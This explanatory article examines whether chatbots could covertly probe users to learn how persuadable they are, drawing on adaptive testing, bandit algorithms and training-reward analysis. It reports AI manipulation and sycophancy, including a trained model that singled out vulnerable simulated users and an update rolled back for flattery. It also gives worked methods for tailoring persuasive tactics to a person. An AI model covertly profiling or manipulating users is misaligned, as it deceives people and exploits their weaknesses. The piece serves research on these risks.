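# Can chatbots covertly run adaptive experiments on users to learn how persuadable they are?

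## What it would mean for a chatbot to experiment on its user

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that developers train on vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, and then train further to hold conversations. People ask chatbots for advice on health, money and politics, so the replies can change what people believe and do. People differ in how easily they are persuaded and in which tactics work on them. A persuadability trait is a lasting characteristic that predicts these differences, such as a habit of deferring to experts.

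A psychologist could measure how persuadable someone is with an adaptive test, which picks each question based on the earlier answers. A chatbot could do something similar in ordinary conversation. Training that rewards it for pleasing people or keeping them talking might even reinforce this behavior, so a model could learn it without any developer asking for it or the user being aware of it. Much of the relevant evidence supports weaker claims but is easy to mistake for evidence of this kind of covert testing.

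In an invented conversation, a homeowner asks a chatbot whether to replace an old gas boiler with a heat pump. The chatbot makes some general points and then asks, "Do you usually go with what experts say?" The homeowner answers, "Mostly," and mentions following a surgeon's instructions exactly after a knee operation. A few messages later, the homeowner hesitates over the price, and the chatbot replies that heating engineers recommend the switch.

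Perhaps the chatbot was asking an ordinary clarifying question to decide whether to give a recommendation or the figures behind it, much as it would ask for a budget before recommending a laptop. But chatbots often don't ask such questions when they need to. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information, yet the models tested asked a follow-up question in fewer than 11 percent of those cases.

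Alternatively, the question may have been small talk and the chatbot inferred the homeowner's traits from the remark about the surgeon, which the homeowner volunteered. Estimating a user's traits from whatever the user says is passive inference. Changing a response to suit that estimate is tailoring, and the appeal to heating engineers would be an example.

The remaining possibility is active testing, in which the chatbot asked partly to learn about the homeowner from the answer. If the homeowner said yes, the chatbot would have reason to cite engineers, and if not, it might tell a story about satisfied neighbors instead.

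A little notation makes the difference exact. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, give each user a hidden type *u*, and give the chatbot a belief *b*(*u*), which is a probability for each type. Each reply changes the belief by Bayes' rule:

*b*_new(*u*) ∝ P(reply | conversation so far, chatbot's utterance, *u*) × *b*_old(*u*)

Suppose that half of all homeowners defer to experts, and that 80 percent of those who defer would say yes to the chatbot's question, compared with 30 percent of the rest. A yes raises the probability that this homeowner defers from 50 to about 73 percent, and a no lowers it to about 22 percent. Asking how old the boiler is would leave the probability at 50 percent, because both types would answer alike. In passive inference, the chatbot applies the rule to whatever reply the user gives. In tailoring,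 it chooses the utterance with the best expected result under its current belief. In active testing, it also considers how much an utterance is likely to change that belief. A real language model's behavior would have to resemble what the formula describes, but the model need not contain anything that looks like *b*(*u*).

### Four claims of increasing strength

The claim that a chatbot experiments on its users to learn how persuadable they are breaks into four:

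1. The model represents the trait: its internal state carries information about it.
2. The model tailors its replies to the trait.
3. The model chooses some utterances in order to learn the trait.
4. Training produced that choice without anyone asking for it.

Researchers can look for evidence that a model represents a user's trait by fitting a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the trait from the model's internal activations. They need to test the probe on people whose data weren't used to fit it, against an independent measure of the trait. Success would show only that the information is present. Information about a writer helps predict the writer's next word, so a language model may encode a good deal about people that never affects how it answers them.

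An experimenter can show that a chatbot tailors its replies to a user's trait by keeping the request fixed, varying only the cue about the trait, and checking whether the replies shift as the trait would predict. The experimenter can also alter the chatbot's internal estimate of the trait directly and observe the replies. Neither result implies that the chatbot tests its users, because chatbots often receive useful cues without asking for them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model that singled out a vulnerable 2 percent of simulated users, but the cues that identified those users were already in the prompt.

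Active testing leaves a more specific trace. Among utterances that would serve the user equally well, the model should favor those whose replies would reveal more about the trait, and it should stop favoring them once it has the answer. If the homeowner had started by saying they had always distrusted experts, a model testing for deference would have had little reason to ask. The answer should also affect what the model does later. Counting questions isn't enough to identify testing, because a question may be mere politeness and a joke mocking experts can draw out as much as a question would.

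Even when a chatbot is unmistakably testing its user, the cause may be ordinary. An operator (a business that builds a product on the model) may have instructed it to profile customers, or a developer may have rewarded the behavior. Wan and colleagues did the latter openly. They trained a model for tutoring and fitness advice and gave it an extra reward at each turn for improving its guess about the user's type, such as their learning style or lifestyle. Language models played the users. Wan and colleagues found that this model drew out more about its users than one trained on the same kind of conversation without the extra reward. So a language model can learn to test users actively when its training rewards that directly. The comparison suggests that a reward for the conversation's outcome alone teaches this less readily. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of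 telling, from a single reward at the end, which early question helped to earn it.

A model may also be imitating sales conversations, which are full of questions that size up the customer. To support the strongest claim, researchers therefore have to compare the same model before and after training, with no reward term for learning about users and no instruction to do so. A second training run, identical except that users' answers don't help the model earn reward, would provide better evidence. If testing increased in the first run but not in the second, the reward would be the likely cause.

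### What "covert" and "adaptive experiment" mean here

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is attempting to change their behavior, beliefs or preferences. Awareness is hard to measure because, as they point out, asking people whether a system influenced them may itself lead them to say yes. A simpler criterion is enough for tests. A test is covert if nobody has disclosed it to the user, whether or not anything like intention is behind it. The heat-pump question would therefore be covert if it served as a test, but a personality quiz that announces its purpose is not, even if the user forgets the announcement.

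Leaving intention out has a precedent. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) borrow the idea of functional deception from the study of animal signals. The signal must mislead the receiver to the signaler's benefit, but the signaler needs no beliefs or intentions. They prefer this idea because it is difficult to ascribe intent to AI systems. By the same reasoning, "chosen for its informativeness" can mean simply that, other things being equal, the model is more likely to produce an utterance the more revealing the answer would be.

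In an adaptive experiment, the chatbot bases its next message on the user's earlier replies and chooses it to learn about the user. Any competent conversation meets the first condition, so only the second distinguishes an experiment from ordinary conversation. A fixed questionnaire given to every user is not adaptive, even if it reveals a lot.

Developers have drawn a similar line in their stated aims. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks its model to seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, to pursue no hidden agendas, and to avoid persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. A covert test of persuadability would be hard to reconcile with these aims. However, the document describes Anthropic's aims, not how the model actually behaves.

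### How developers train chat models

Training starts with next-word prediction, in which the model learns to predict the word that comes next in text drawn largely from the web. Some of that text was written to persuade, and Carroll and colleagues note that models trained on it seem to pick up persuasive and manipulative ways of writing without further encouragement.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a plain account of what follows. The company fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal responses, then has it write responses to prompts, rates these with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely. In preference training, the ratings reflect what raters or users prefer, or what a second model predicts they would prefer. That second model, the reward model, typically learns from pairs of responses. It gives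 each response a score *r*, and developers fit the scores so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means that A wins about 73 percent of the time.

A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its response, as Williams and colleagues observe, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. But when users rate the responses, the conversation contains clues about the person rating. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in an April 2025 update. It began withdrawing the update three days after its release because the model had become markedly sycophantic. The company thinks that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

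Engagement training aims at longer conversations, return visits or similar measures of use. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented case, a series of models that Meta developed for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with engagement as the declared goal. Even there, the reward measured engagement indirectly, mainly through trained annotators who ranked responses by how engaging they were. Meta used predictions of user behavior, such as whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, only to help select training examples. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which concerns the Meta AI assistant, describes a reward closer to users' own behavior. Its reward model predicts whether a user will give a response a "Love" reaction, a signal chosen partly because it correlated with whether new users were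 still active in their second week.

For active testing, the most important choice is whether the reward covers one reply or a whole conversation. A testing question uses up a turn and helps only later, if at all. Meta's method optimized only the final response in fixed, partial conversations, so a question got no reward for the better replies it made possible. User ratings also worked against questions. Nie and colleagues found that people often didn't give a thumbs-up to an early clarifying response but gave one to the concrete answer that followed, so models trained to predict the thumbs-up favored wordy answers over questions.

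Rewarding the conversation changes this. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) scored each reply by simulating how the conversation might continue and judging the result. Their models asked more questions about what users wanted from the task, and in a trial with 201 people writing documents, satisfaction rose by 17.6 percent. But a reward based on a question's later benefits doesn't depend on its subject, so a question about the user's deference to experts would also be rewarded if the answer helped. Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that optimizing over longer horizons leaves more room for manipulation. They also stress that a system may have an incentive and never act on it because it lacks the data, training or capacity.

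### Three possible experimenters

Some chatbot companies experiment on their users. Meta assigned users at random to a new model or the current one, typically 10 percent of traffic to each, and compared engagement over seven days. Seven of the eight models it deployed after the public launch did better than the model they were compared with, with gains of up to 19.4 percent in how much active users engaged. OpenAI runs small tests of the same kind, known as A/B tests. These tests measure the average effect of a model. They do not estimate how persuadable a given person is, and they do not require the model itself to test anyone.

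Experimentation can also happen during training. The model gives varied responses to many users, or to raters and simulated users, and training reinforces the responses that receive high reward. Over thousands of conversations, this could adjust the model's weights so that it appeals to authority when people mention their surgeons, because such appeals work on them. No single conversation would need to contain a test. The finished model would already be able to tailor its appeals to the homeowner, using what it passively inferred about them from the conversation.

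Of the three, only the model within a conversation would have to ask the homeowner about experts in order to learn from the answer. Its weights stay fixed while it talks, so it can learn about the homeowner only from the text in its context, including any notes that a memory feature has carried over from earlier chats. It also has few turns in which to learn, and each turn it uses for a test is one it could have used to persuade.

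## How adaptive tests and bandit algorithms learn about a person

A chatbot built to learn how to persuade someone within a single conversation could use two kinds of mathematical methods. Psychologists have developed computerized adaptive testing (CAT) to measure traits with few questions. Statisticians and computer scientists have developed bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among options and learn from the results which one gives the highest reward. Both adapt to the individual, but an adaptive test selects questions to measure a trait, while a bandit algorithm gathers information only to increase its reward. The two methods would leave different patterns in a chatbot's transcripts.

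### Predicting a single answer

Adaptive tests rely on item response theory, which predicts a person's answer to each question, or item, from a hidden trait. The older approach was to add up a person's answers, but *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains that totals work poorly when people have answered different items. Item response theory avoids this problem by describing each person with one number and each item with its own numbers.

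In the widely used two-parameter model, the probability that a person says yes to an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Suppose the trait is deference to experts. Then θ (theta) is how deferential the homeowner is, on a scale where the average person scores 0 and about two thirds of people fall between −1 and 1. The item's difficulty, *b*, is the level of deference at which a person is equally likely to say yes or no. (This *b* is unrelated to the belief *b*(*u*) in the previous section.) "Do you usually go with what experts say?" might have a difficulty of 0. "Would you follow an expert's advice even if you thought it was wrong?" might have a difficulty of 2, because only very deferential people would agree. The item's discrimination, *a*, is how steeply the chance of a yes rises with deference around that point. If *a* were 0, everyone would be equally likely to say yes, so the answer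 would not help estimate θ.

Developers use the same S-shaped curve to fit reward models to pairs of responses, with the gap between two scores replacing the gap between person and item. The questions don't need right answers, and psychologists apply the curve to personality and mental health as well as to exams. Survey researchers have used it too. *Dynamic Question Ordering in Online Surveys* (2016) describes a study by Montgomery and Cutler in which an adaptive questionnaire was 40 percent shorter than a conventional one and measured people's political knowledge more accurately.

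### Choosing the next question

An adaptive test needs a way to compare items before asking them. The usual yardstick is Fisher information, a measure of how much the answer to an item is expected to sharpen the estimate of the trait. For a yes-or-no item it equals *a*²P(1 − P). As Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, this is highest when P is 0.5, so that the answer is as uncertain as it can be, and approaches zero when the answer is nearly certain. The test then runs in a loop:

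1. Estimate θ from the answers so far. Before there are any, the estimate comes from a prior, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Pick the unused item with the most Fisher information at that estimate.
3. Ask it and update the estimate in light of the answer.
4. Stop if the estimate is precise enough. Otherwise, pick another item.

Suppose the current estimate for the homeowner is 0 and both questions above have a discrimination of 1.5. For the question with difficulty 0, P is 0.5 and the information is 1.5² × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.56. For the question with difficulty 2, P is about 0.047 and the information is 0.10. The test therefore uses the easier question, whether the homeowner usually goes with what experts say. Starting from the standard normal prior, a yes would raise the estimate from 0 to about 0.53 and shrink its uncertainty from 1 to about 0.85. The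 best next question would then be slightly harder to agree with. After a no, the estimate would fall by the same amount and the best next question would be slightly easier to agree with.

Information from separate answers adds up, and the standard error of the estimate (its typical margin of error) is 1 divided by the square root of the total. Sixteen items that each give 0.56 provide a total of 9, for a standard error of 0.33. If the items had a discrimination of only 0.5, each would give at most 0.06. Sixteen of them would leave a standard error of 1.0, as large as the spread across the whole population. The standard normal prior contributes as much information as those sixteen answers, so combining the two lowers the standard error to 0.71.

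Weak items of this kind are perhaps closer to what a chatbot could work with. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, used a bank of 2,815 professionally written medical questions with discriminations from 0.44 to 1.52. A question slipped into a conversation about boilers may well discriminate no better than the weakest of these. Starting from the standard normal prior, a tester would need about 18 items with a discrimination of 1.5 to reach a standard error of 0.3, a common target, or about 162 items with a discrimination of 0.5.

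With good items, an adaptive test needs far fewer questions. Zheng and colleagues tested 38 language models in place of students and stopped at a standard error of 0.3. The test used about 37 questions, or 1.3 percent of the full bank, and its scores correlated at 0.988 with scores from the full bank.

Frederic Lord, a pioneer of adaptive testing, argued for the maximum-information rule in 1980, and *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009) describes a proof that it is the best possible rule in the long run. Early in a test, though, it can do badly. If the homeowner's true level is 2 but the estimate is still 0, the item with difficulty 0 appears to offer 0.56 units of information but really offers 0.10, because someone that deferential will almost certainly say yes. A weak item with the same difficulty loses much less, falling from 0.06 to 0.05. Chen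 and colleagues describe a remedy, due to Chang and Ying, that uses the less discriminating items first and saves the most discriminating for later, but a conversation may end before those are used.

### Learning which tactic works

Bandit algorithms take their name from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. In the standard problem, a gambler faces a machine with several levers, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. The gambler can exploit what they already know by pulling the lever with the best record, or explore by pulling another, which may cost money now but could help them find a better one. For a persuader, the levers could be tactics, such as citing heating engineers or telling a story about satisfied neighbors, and the payout could be the homeowner agreeing to get a quote.

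A greedy algorithm, which always chooses the option with the best record, can get stuck on a worse one. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options that succeed 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time. If the worst option succeeds on the first two tries, the algorithm can keep choosing it forever, because its estimate for each untried option stays at 50 percent.

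Thompson sampling, which W. R. Thompson proposed in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, avoids the trap by making choices partly at random. It represents what is known about each tactic's success rate as a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 that depends on two counts. With no prior evidence, both counts start at 1. At each turn, the algorithm draws a random success rate from each tactic's distribution and uses the tactic with the highest draw. It then adds 1 to that tactic's first count if the tactic succeeded, or to its second count if it failed.

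Suppose appeals to engineers have worked three times and failed once, and the story about neighbors has been tried once and failed. The distributions are Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 0.67, for engineers and Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 0.33, for neighbors. A greedy rule would cite engineers again. Thompson sampling usually would too, but one time in seven the draw for neighbors would be higher, and it would use that story instead. If the story then worked, its distribution would become Beta(2, 2) and its chance of being selected next would double to two in seven, while if it failed, the chance would halve to one in fourteen. Russo and colleagues note that, in general, each option's chance of selection equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that it is the best one.

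Researchers judge bandit algorithms by their regret, meaning the reward they lose compared with using the best option every time. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), the expected regret of Thompson sampling with *K* options and *T* attempts grows no faster than a constant times √(*KT* ln *T*). The average loss per attempt therefore shrinks toward zero as attempts accumulate. This guarantee is useful for a website with a million visitors, but of little use when a chatbot tries only five arguments about a heat pump on one person.

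*Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention* (Kaptein and van Halteren, 2012) reports a trial of Thompson sampling on users of a commercial exercise program. Users wore an activity monitor and received an email reminder if they hadn't uploaded its data for three days, and another after six. A reminder could cite expert advice, mention what other users did, stress an opportunity not to be missed, or make no special appeal. The system kept a separate Beta distribution for each tactic with each user, and counted a success if the user uploaded data within 24 hours of opening the email.

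The trial covered 1,129 users, who received about nine reminders each. Reminders became less effective with repetition, and the decline was slower with the adaptive system than with the standard reminder or the appeal that had scored best in a pretest. But it was not significantly slower than when tactics were chosen at random (p = .13). Over the whole trial, the standard reminder had the highest success rate, at 28.5 percent, compared with 26.3 percent for the adaptive system. So there is little evidence that learning about individuals helped beyond the benefit of varying the message. This isn't surprising, since nine reminders spread over four kinds of message give only about two observations of each kind per user.

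When an algorithm has little data on one person, it can borrow evidence from other people. *Rapidly Personalizing Mobile Health Treatment Policies with Limited Data* (2020) argues for this approach in health apps, where learning about each user separately is slow because the data are noisy and there are few observations per day. In an example from Kaptein and van Halteren, an appeal to authority works 70 percent of the time in general but has worked only 30 percent of the time on one person. The best estimate for that person lies between the two.

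### Using facts about the person

A contextual bandit goes further and uses facts about the person, known as the context, to decide which tactic to try. It could learn from thousands of users that citing engineers works on people who mention following a surgeon's instructions, and then cite engineers in its very first attempt with the homeowner. In a simple version, each tactic has its own weight for each fact:

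expected reward of a tactic = *w*₀ + *w*₁ × (fact 1) + *w*₂ × (fact 2) + …

The algorithm uses Thompson sampling to draw a plausible set of weights, then chooses the tactic that scores highest for this person under those weights. In the terms used earlier, this is tailoring based on passive inference.

To learn which tactic works best on which person, a bandit needs to weight facts about the person separately for each tactic. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) used a contextual bandit to choose among four types of motivational message, such as stressing the benefits of exercise or the costs of inactivity. Each day, participants reported things like how confident they felt about exercising. In the paper's formula, however, these facts raise or lower the expected rating of every message type by the same amount, so they can make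 the estimates less noisy but can't change which type has the highest expected rating. Song and colleagues also tested whether the facts mattered more for some message types than for others, and found little evidence that they did.

Their results suggest the choice of message type mattered less than the writing. Fifty-four participants rated 941 messages on a five-point scale. When the messages were fixed templates, those chosen by the bandit averaged 2.76 and those chosen at random averaged 2.62. When a language model wrote the messages, the average was 3.79 whether the bandit or the language model chose the type. Some of the improvement over the templates may be due to length, since the templates were short.

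The participants in this study answered the same questions every day, so the bandit never chose the questions. Newer "conversational" bandits, which Song and colleagues mention, are more like a test because they spend several turns drawing out key information before acting.

### Accuracy and reward

An adaptive test is designed to reach a given level of accuracy with as few items as possible. Whether a question pleases, bores or persuades the person answering doesn't affect the score. A bandit algorithm, by contrast, maximizes reward, and improves its estimates only as far as they help it choose. If citing engineers works better than any other tactic on deferential and skeptical people alike, the algorithm will settle on that tactic without determining whether the homeowner is deferential or skeptical. It may estimate only the success rates of tactics and never a trait. *Personalizing persuasive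 technologies* describes building what it calls a persuasion profile both explicitly, from standardized questionnaires, and implicitly, from how people behave.

Estimating how well every tactic works conflicts with maximizing reward, because the experimenter has to keep using the poor tactics. *Regret Minimization and Statistical Inference in Online Decision Making with High-dimensional Covariates* (2024) cites a result by Simchi-Levi and Wang that, in the worst case, the variance of the estimate multiplied by the regret (the lost reward) stays roughly constant. Halving the variance would then roughly double the regret. Choosing tactics purely at random gives good estimates, but the regret grows in proportion to the number of attempts.

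Data from a bandit algorithm are also hard to analyze. *Efficient Inference Without Trading-off Regret in Bandits* (Deliu, Williams and Villar, 2021) lists biased estimates, more false positives and less power to detect real differences. The bias arises because the algorithm rarely retries a tactic that fails early by chance, so the estimate for that tactic tends to stay too low. Even if a chatbot's choice of tactics improved over a conversation, its estimates of how the person responds to each one might be inaccurate.

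The aims can be more similar when rewards during the conversation don't count. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) describes a problem in which the algorithm first experiments freely and is judged only on the option it recommends at the end. A sales conversation is somewhat similar if only the final purchase matters. But the goal is still to find the best option, which *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) distinguishes from estimating all the options accurately.

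Thompson sampling is also limited as a method of active testing, because it only picks actions that might be the best and so never picks one solely for what it reveals. Russo and colleagues imagine a set of ordinary actions, exactly one of which earns the top reward, and an extra action that never earns it but reveals which ordinary action does. With ten ordinary actions, Thompson sampling would try them one by one and need 5.5 attempts on average to find the right one. An algorithm that used the revealing action would know the answer after one turn. The question "Do you usually go with what experts say?" is a revealing action. It doesn't persuade the user of anything, so a chatbot that used Thompson sampling to choose among persuasive tactics would never ask it.

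Other algorithms do consider what an action would reveal as well as the reward it would bring. Russo and colleagues name two, the knowledge gradient and information-directed sampling. A chatbot that behaved like these might ask a user about deference, but only if the answer could change what it did next. This comes closest to a chatbot that tests its users because testing increases its reward.

### What each would look like in a transcript

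Suppose the homeowner has said yes to the question about experts. A chatbot that behaved like an adaptive test would then ask a question that is harder to say yes to, such as whether the homeowner had ever taken an expert's advice against their own judgment. If the homeowner had said no, it would ask an easier one. It would tend to ask questions whose answers were hard to predict from the conversation so far. It would keep asking even if every possible answer led to the same recommendation, and it would stop once the trait was clear, whether or not the homeowner had agreed to anything.

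If the chatbot behaved like a bandit, the transcript would contain attempts at persuasion rather than questions about the person. The chatbot would cite engineers, switch to citing the neighbors if that failed, and return to whatever had worked. It would switch less often as evidence built up, and drop weak tactics after a try or two. If it used Thompson sampling, replaying the same conversation many times would produce different tactics, each in proportion to its probability of being the best. These patterns alone would prove little, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and salespeople also change approach after a refusal.

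A contextual bandit that had finished learning would be the hardest to recognize. It would cite engineers soon after the remark about the surgeon, with no sign of experimentation, because it would have run its experiments in other people's conversations.

The most telling pattern would be for the chatbot to ask about the homeowner's character only when the choice of tactic was in doubt. An ordinary adaptive test would include the question either way, and a bandit without revealing actions would never include it. There might be only one or two such questions, because short conversations leave little room for exploration. Russo and colleagues make the same point about a gambler who is waiting for friends. A gambler who expects fewer plays than there are levers does better to stay with the best of the first few than to keep trying new ones.

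### What a conversation lacks

The precision of an adaptive test depends on conditions that a chat rarely meets. One condition is that the test uses calibrated items, whose difficulty and discrimination are known in advance. Zheng and colleagues calibrated their questions using answers from more than 40,000 medical students. A chatbot usually composes new sentences for each user, and nobody has estimated the difficulty or discrimination of a question like "Do you usually go with what experts say?" when it is asked mid-conversation. A language model may have learned roughly how different people answer such questions from the text it was trained on. But if it overestimated how discriminating its questions were, it would become too confident about the user.

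The models behind these tests also assume that θ stays the same throughout the test. That is reasonable for an hour-long exam, but a persuasive conversation is supposed to change the person, and a pointed question about trusting experts could make someone warier of them. Reactions also vary with passing states. In the exercise study, Song and colleagues found that people rated messages higher when they were in a better mood. Whether persuadability is a stable trait at all is a separate question.

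Answers in a conversation are also unlikely to be independent. Item response theory assumes that once a person's trait is known, their answer to one item doesn't help predict their answer to another. Zheng and colleagues checked this for their medical questions and found no pair with a leftover correlation above 0.20. In conversation, people try to stay consistent with what they have just said, which Kaptein and van Halteren list as a standard principle of persuasion. The homeowner who has answered "Mostly" may agree with the next question partly to stay consistent, so sixteen such answers could provide far less information than sixteen independent ones.

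Answers can also depend on traits the tester isn't interested in. A yes may reflect politeness, or ignorance about heat pumps, rather than deference. *On the Asymptotics of Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Lee and Li, 2026) shows how a test can handle such nuisance traits by choosing items that also limit the uncertainty about them. The tester must know how strongly the answer to each item depends on each trait, which again requires calibration.

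Finally, an adaptive test has a stopping rule, whereas a chat ends when the user has what they came for or loses interest, which might be after three replies. Three answers to items with a discrimination of 0.5, combined with the prior, would leave a standard error of about 0.92, which is hardly better than knowing only the population average.

These figures assume yes-or-no answers, and a conversation can yield much more information. The homeowner's single story about the knee operation gives evidence about deference, health and attitude to risk. Language models can also run adaptive tests when told to. A chatbot therefore might need far fewer than 162 questions to form a useful impression.

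## When a training reward would make it pay to test the user

Asking "Do you usually go with what experts say?" uses up one of the chatbot's turns, so it increases total reward only if the answer later adds more reward than another use of that turn would have. The standard way to analyze this trade-off is as a partially observable Markov decision process, a problem in which someone makes a series of decisions for reward without seeing everything that affects the results. Wan and colleagues treat personalized conversation this way. The chatbot sees the conversation so far, *s*, but not the user's type, *u*, which stays the same throughout. The type influences both what the user says next and how much reward each utterance earns, so the chatbot has to act on its belief about the type, *b*(*u*).

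The most reward the chatbot can expect from any point onward is

*V*(*s*, *b*) = max over *a* of [ Σ *b*(*u*) *R*(*s*, *a*, *u*) + γ E *V*(*s*′, *b*′) ]

Here *a* is an utterance. The first term is its immediate reward, averaged over the possible user types. The second term is the expected reward from the rest of the conversation, which starts from a longer transcript *s*′ and an updated belief *b*′. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

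The formula contains no bonus for curiosity, but a question can still earn more total reward than a persuasive appeal. Even if it earns nothing immediately, it can lead to a belief that improves later choices. The extra reward from those choices is the question's value of information. Under an optimal policy, meaning a rule for choosing utterances that achieves *V*, the chatbot asks the question when this value exceeds the reward lost by using a turn to ask, unless another utterance does better. Kenton and colleagues use "incentive" for secondary objectives of this kind, in which a system learns about or influences parts of its environment in pursuit of its main objective.

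### What an answer is worth

A hypothetical chatbot advises people on renovating their homes. It makes one suggestion per turn and earns one point whenever the user accepts. It can support a suggestion by citing either the likely savings or engineers. Citing savings is a generic tactic that succeeds 30 percent of the time with every user. Citing engineers succeeds 50 percent of the time with the fifth of users who defer to experts and 20 percent of the time with the rest.

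Without information about the user's type, the chatbot does best by always citing savings, which succeeds 30 percent of the time. Always citing engineers succeeds 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 26 percent of the time. With that information, it can cite engineers to the deferential fifth of users and savings to everyone else, which succeeds 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 34 percent of the time, a gain of 4 percentage points per turn. Asking a question that reveals the type gives up one turn's expected reward, or 30 points. Making that up takes 30 / 4 = 7.5 turns, so the question increases the total reward only if at least 8 turns follow.

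Real answers are less reliable. If the answer identifies the user's type correctly 80 percent of the time, it will suggest deference for 32 percent of users, but only half of those will be deferential. Citing engineers to this mixed group succeeds 35 percent of the time, 5 percentage points more than citing savings, so the average gain is 0.32 × 5 = 1.6 points per turn. Asking the question is therefore worthwhile only if at least 19 turns follow. If the answer is right no more than two thirds of the time, asking gains nothing, because citing savings works at least as well even when the answer suggests deference.

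The chatbot could also learn by citing engineers and observing the result. The first attempt is only slightly less likely to succeed, at 26 percent instead of 30. A success raises the probability that the user is deferential from 20 to 38 percent, just enough to make citing engineers the better tactic. If the chatbot updates its belief after every attempt and stops citing engineers once the other tactic is more likely to work, the experiment increases its expected reward with as few as 6 turns to follow. The experiment still does slightly better than a perfectly revealing question with 8 turns to follow, but the question does better from 9 onward. A reward like this one therefore favors experimenting with tactics over asking about the person in shorter conversations.

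### When the reward comes once, at the end

Many rewards are given only at the end of the conversation, and their effect on testing depends on what earns them. Suppose the user makes a single decision at the end, such as whether to get a quote, and only the last appeal affects it. Asking a question earlier then sacrifices no reward and raises the chance of success from 30 to 34 percent, so it is worthwhile even if only one appeal follows. The question may still put people off, but it is worth asking as long as it drives away fewer than about 12 percent of users, or 5 percent if the answer is right only 80 percent of the time.

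The opposite happens if the chatbot earns a single reward for succeeding at least once and gets a new chance every turn. With six turns, citing savings every time succeeds at least once in 88 percent of conversations, while asking first and then making five well-chosen appeals succeeds in 86 percent. The question helps with the deferential fifth of users, but it uses up an attempt with everyone else. In this example, asking first never raises the overall chance of success, however long the conversation lasts. A real sale probably falls between the two cases, because a salesperson can try several appeals but not an unlimited number.

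### How training could find the strategy by itself

None of these rewards is given for asking questions, so the model would have to learn through training that asking helps. Research on meta-learning, or learning to learn, shows how this can happen. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network on randomly generated slot-machine problems, each with new, hidden success rates for its levers. The network played each problem for a fixed number of pulls, remembering its earlier pulls and their payouts, and its memory was reset before the next problem. Training adjusted the network's weights to increase the total payout over a whole problem, with no reward for exploring. But the best lever differed between problems, so the network could do well on average only by working out which problem it faced.

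With 10 levers and 100 pulls, the network earned 83.5 points on average. An approximation of the Gittins index, a method with optimality guarantees, earned 82.8, and a greedy rule earned 77.1. On the hardest setting, with 50 levers and 500 pulls, the network fell well short of the Gittins index, earning 439 points to its 464. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins index's choices, it matched them, so the shortfall came from the training method, not the network. With 5 levers and only 10 pulls, which is closer to the length of a chat, the network earned 6.7 and the greedy rule 6.6, so exploring added little.

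Training on conversations has the same form if each user is a new problem, the transcript serves as the memory, and the reward covers the whole conversation. Training changes the weights slowly, while the chatbot learns quickly within each conversation. The chatbot's task is harder than the network's because it must judge from the user's words whether an appeal worked, whereas the network received its payout after every pull.

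Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why this kind of training leads toward the behavior the belief formula describes. The training data don't identify the hidden task that produced them, so a network can reduce its average error only by using what it has seen so far. The network with the lowest average error must respond to evidence as Bayes' rule would, even though it never computes the rule explicitly. In one demonstration, a small network learned to predict tosses of coins with unknown biases, and its memory came to track the number of heads and tails it had seen. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, confirmed on prediction and slot-machine tasks that such networks behave much like the optimal solution and share its computational structure. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and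 In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) notes that transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, can reach the same optimum.

In Ortega and colleagues' account, a network trained to imitate experts who already know the task ends up with Thompson sampling, which would never include a question that reveals something about the user but doesn't persuade them. Training on reward over the whole task can instead produce the optimal policy, which would include such questions. This is a reason to look for active testing after reward training in particular, although a model can also learn to ask these questions by copying salespeople who didn't know their customers.

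Ortega and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that training finds the best solution. They also point out that meta-learning can arise without anyone setting up a collection of tasks, and that developers then can't easily control what the network learns. They list this as an open problem in AI safety.

### Four conditions for active testing

Active testing is worthwhile only if the reward also depends on what happens after the question. If each reply gets its own reward and nothing later counts, the second term of the formula disappears. Raters might still reward questions because they like them, but that reward would not depend on what the answer revealed. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the contrasting case, in which maximizing reward over several rounds creates an implicit need to explore early.

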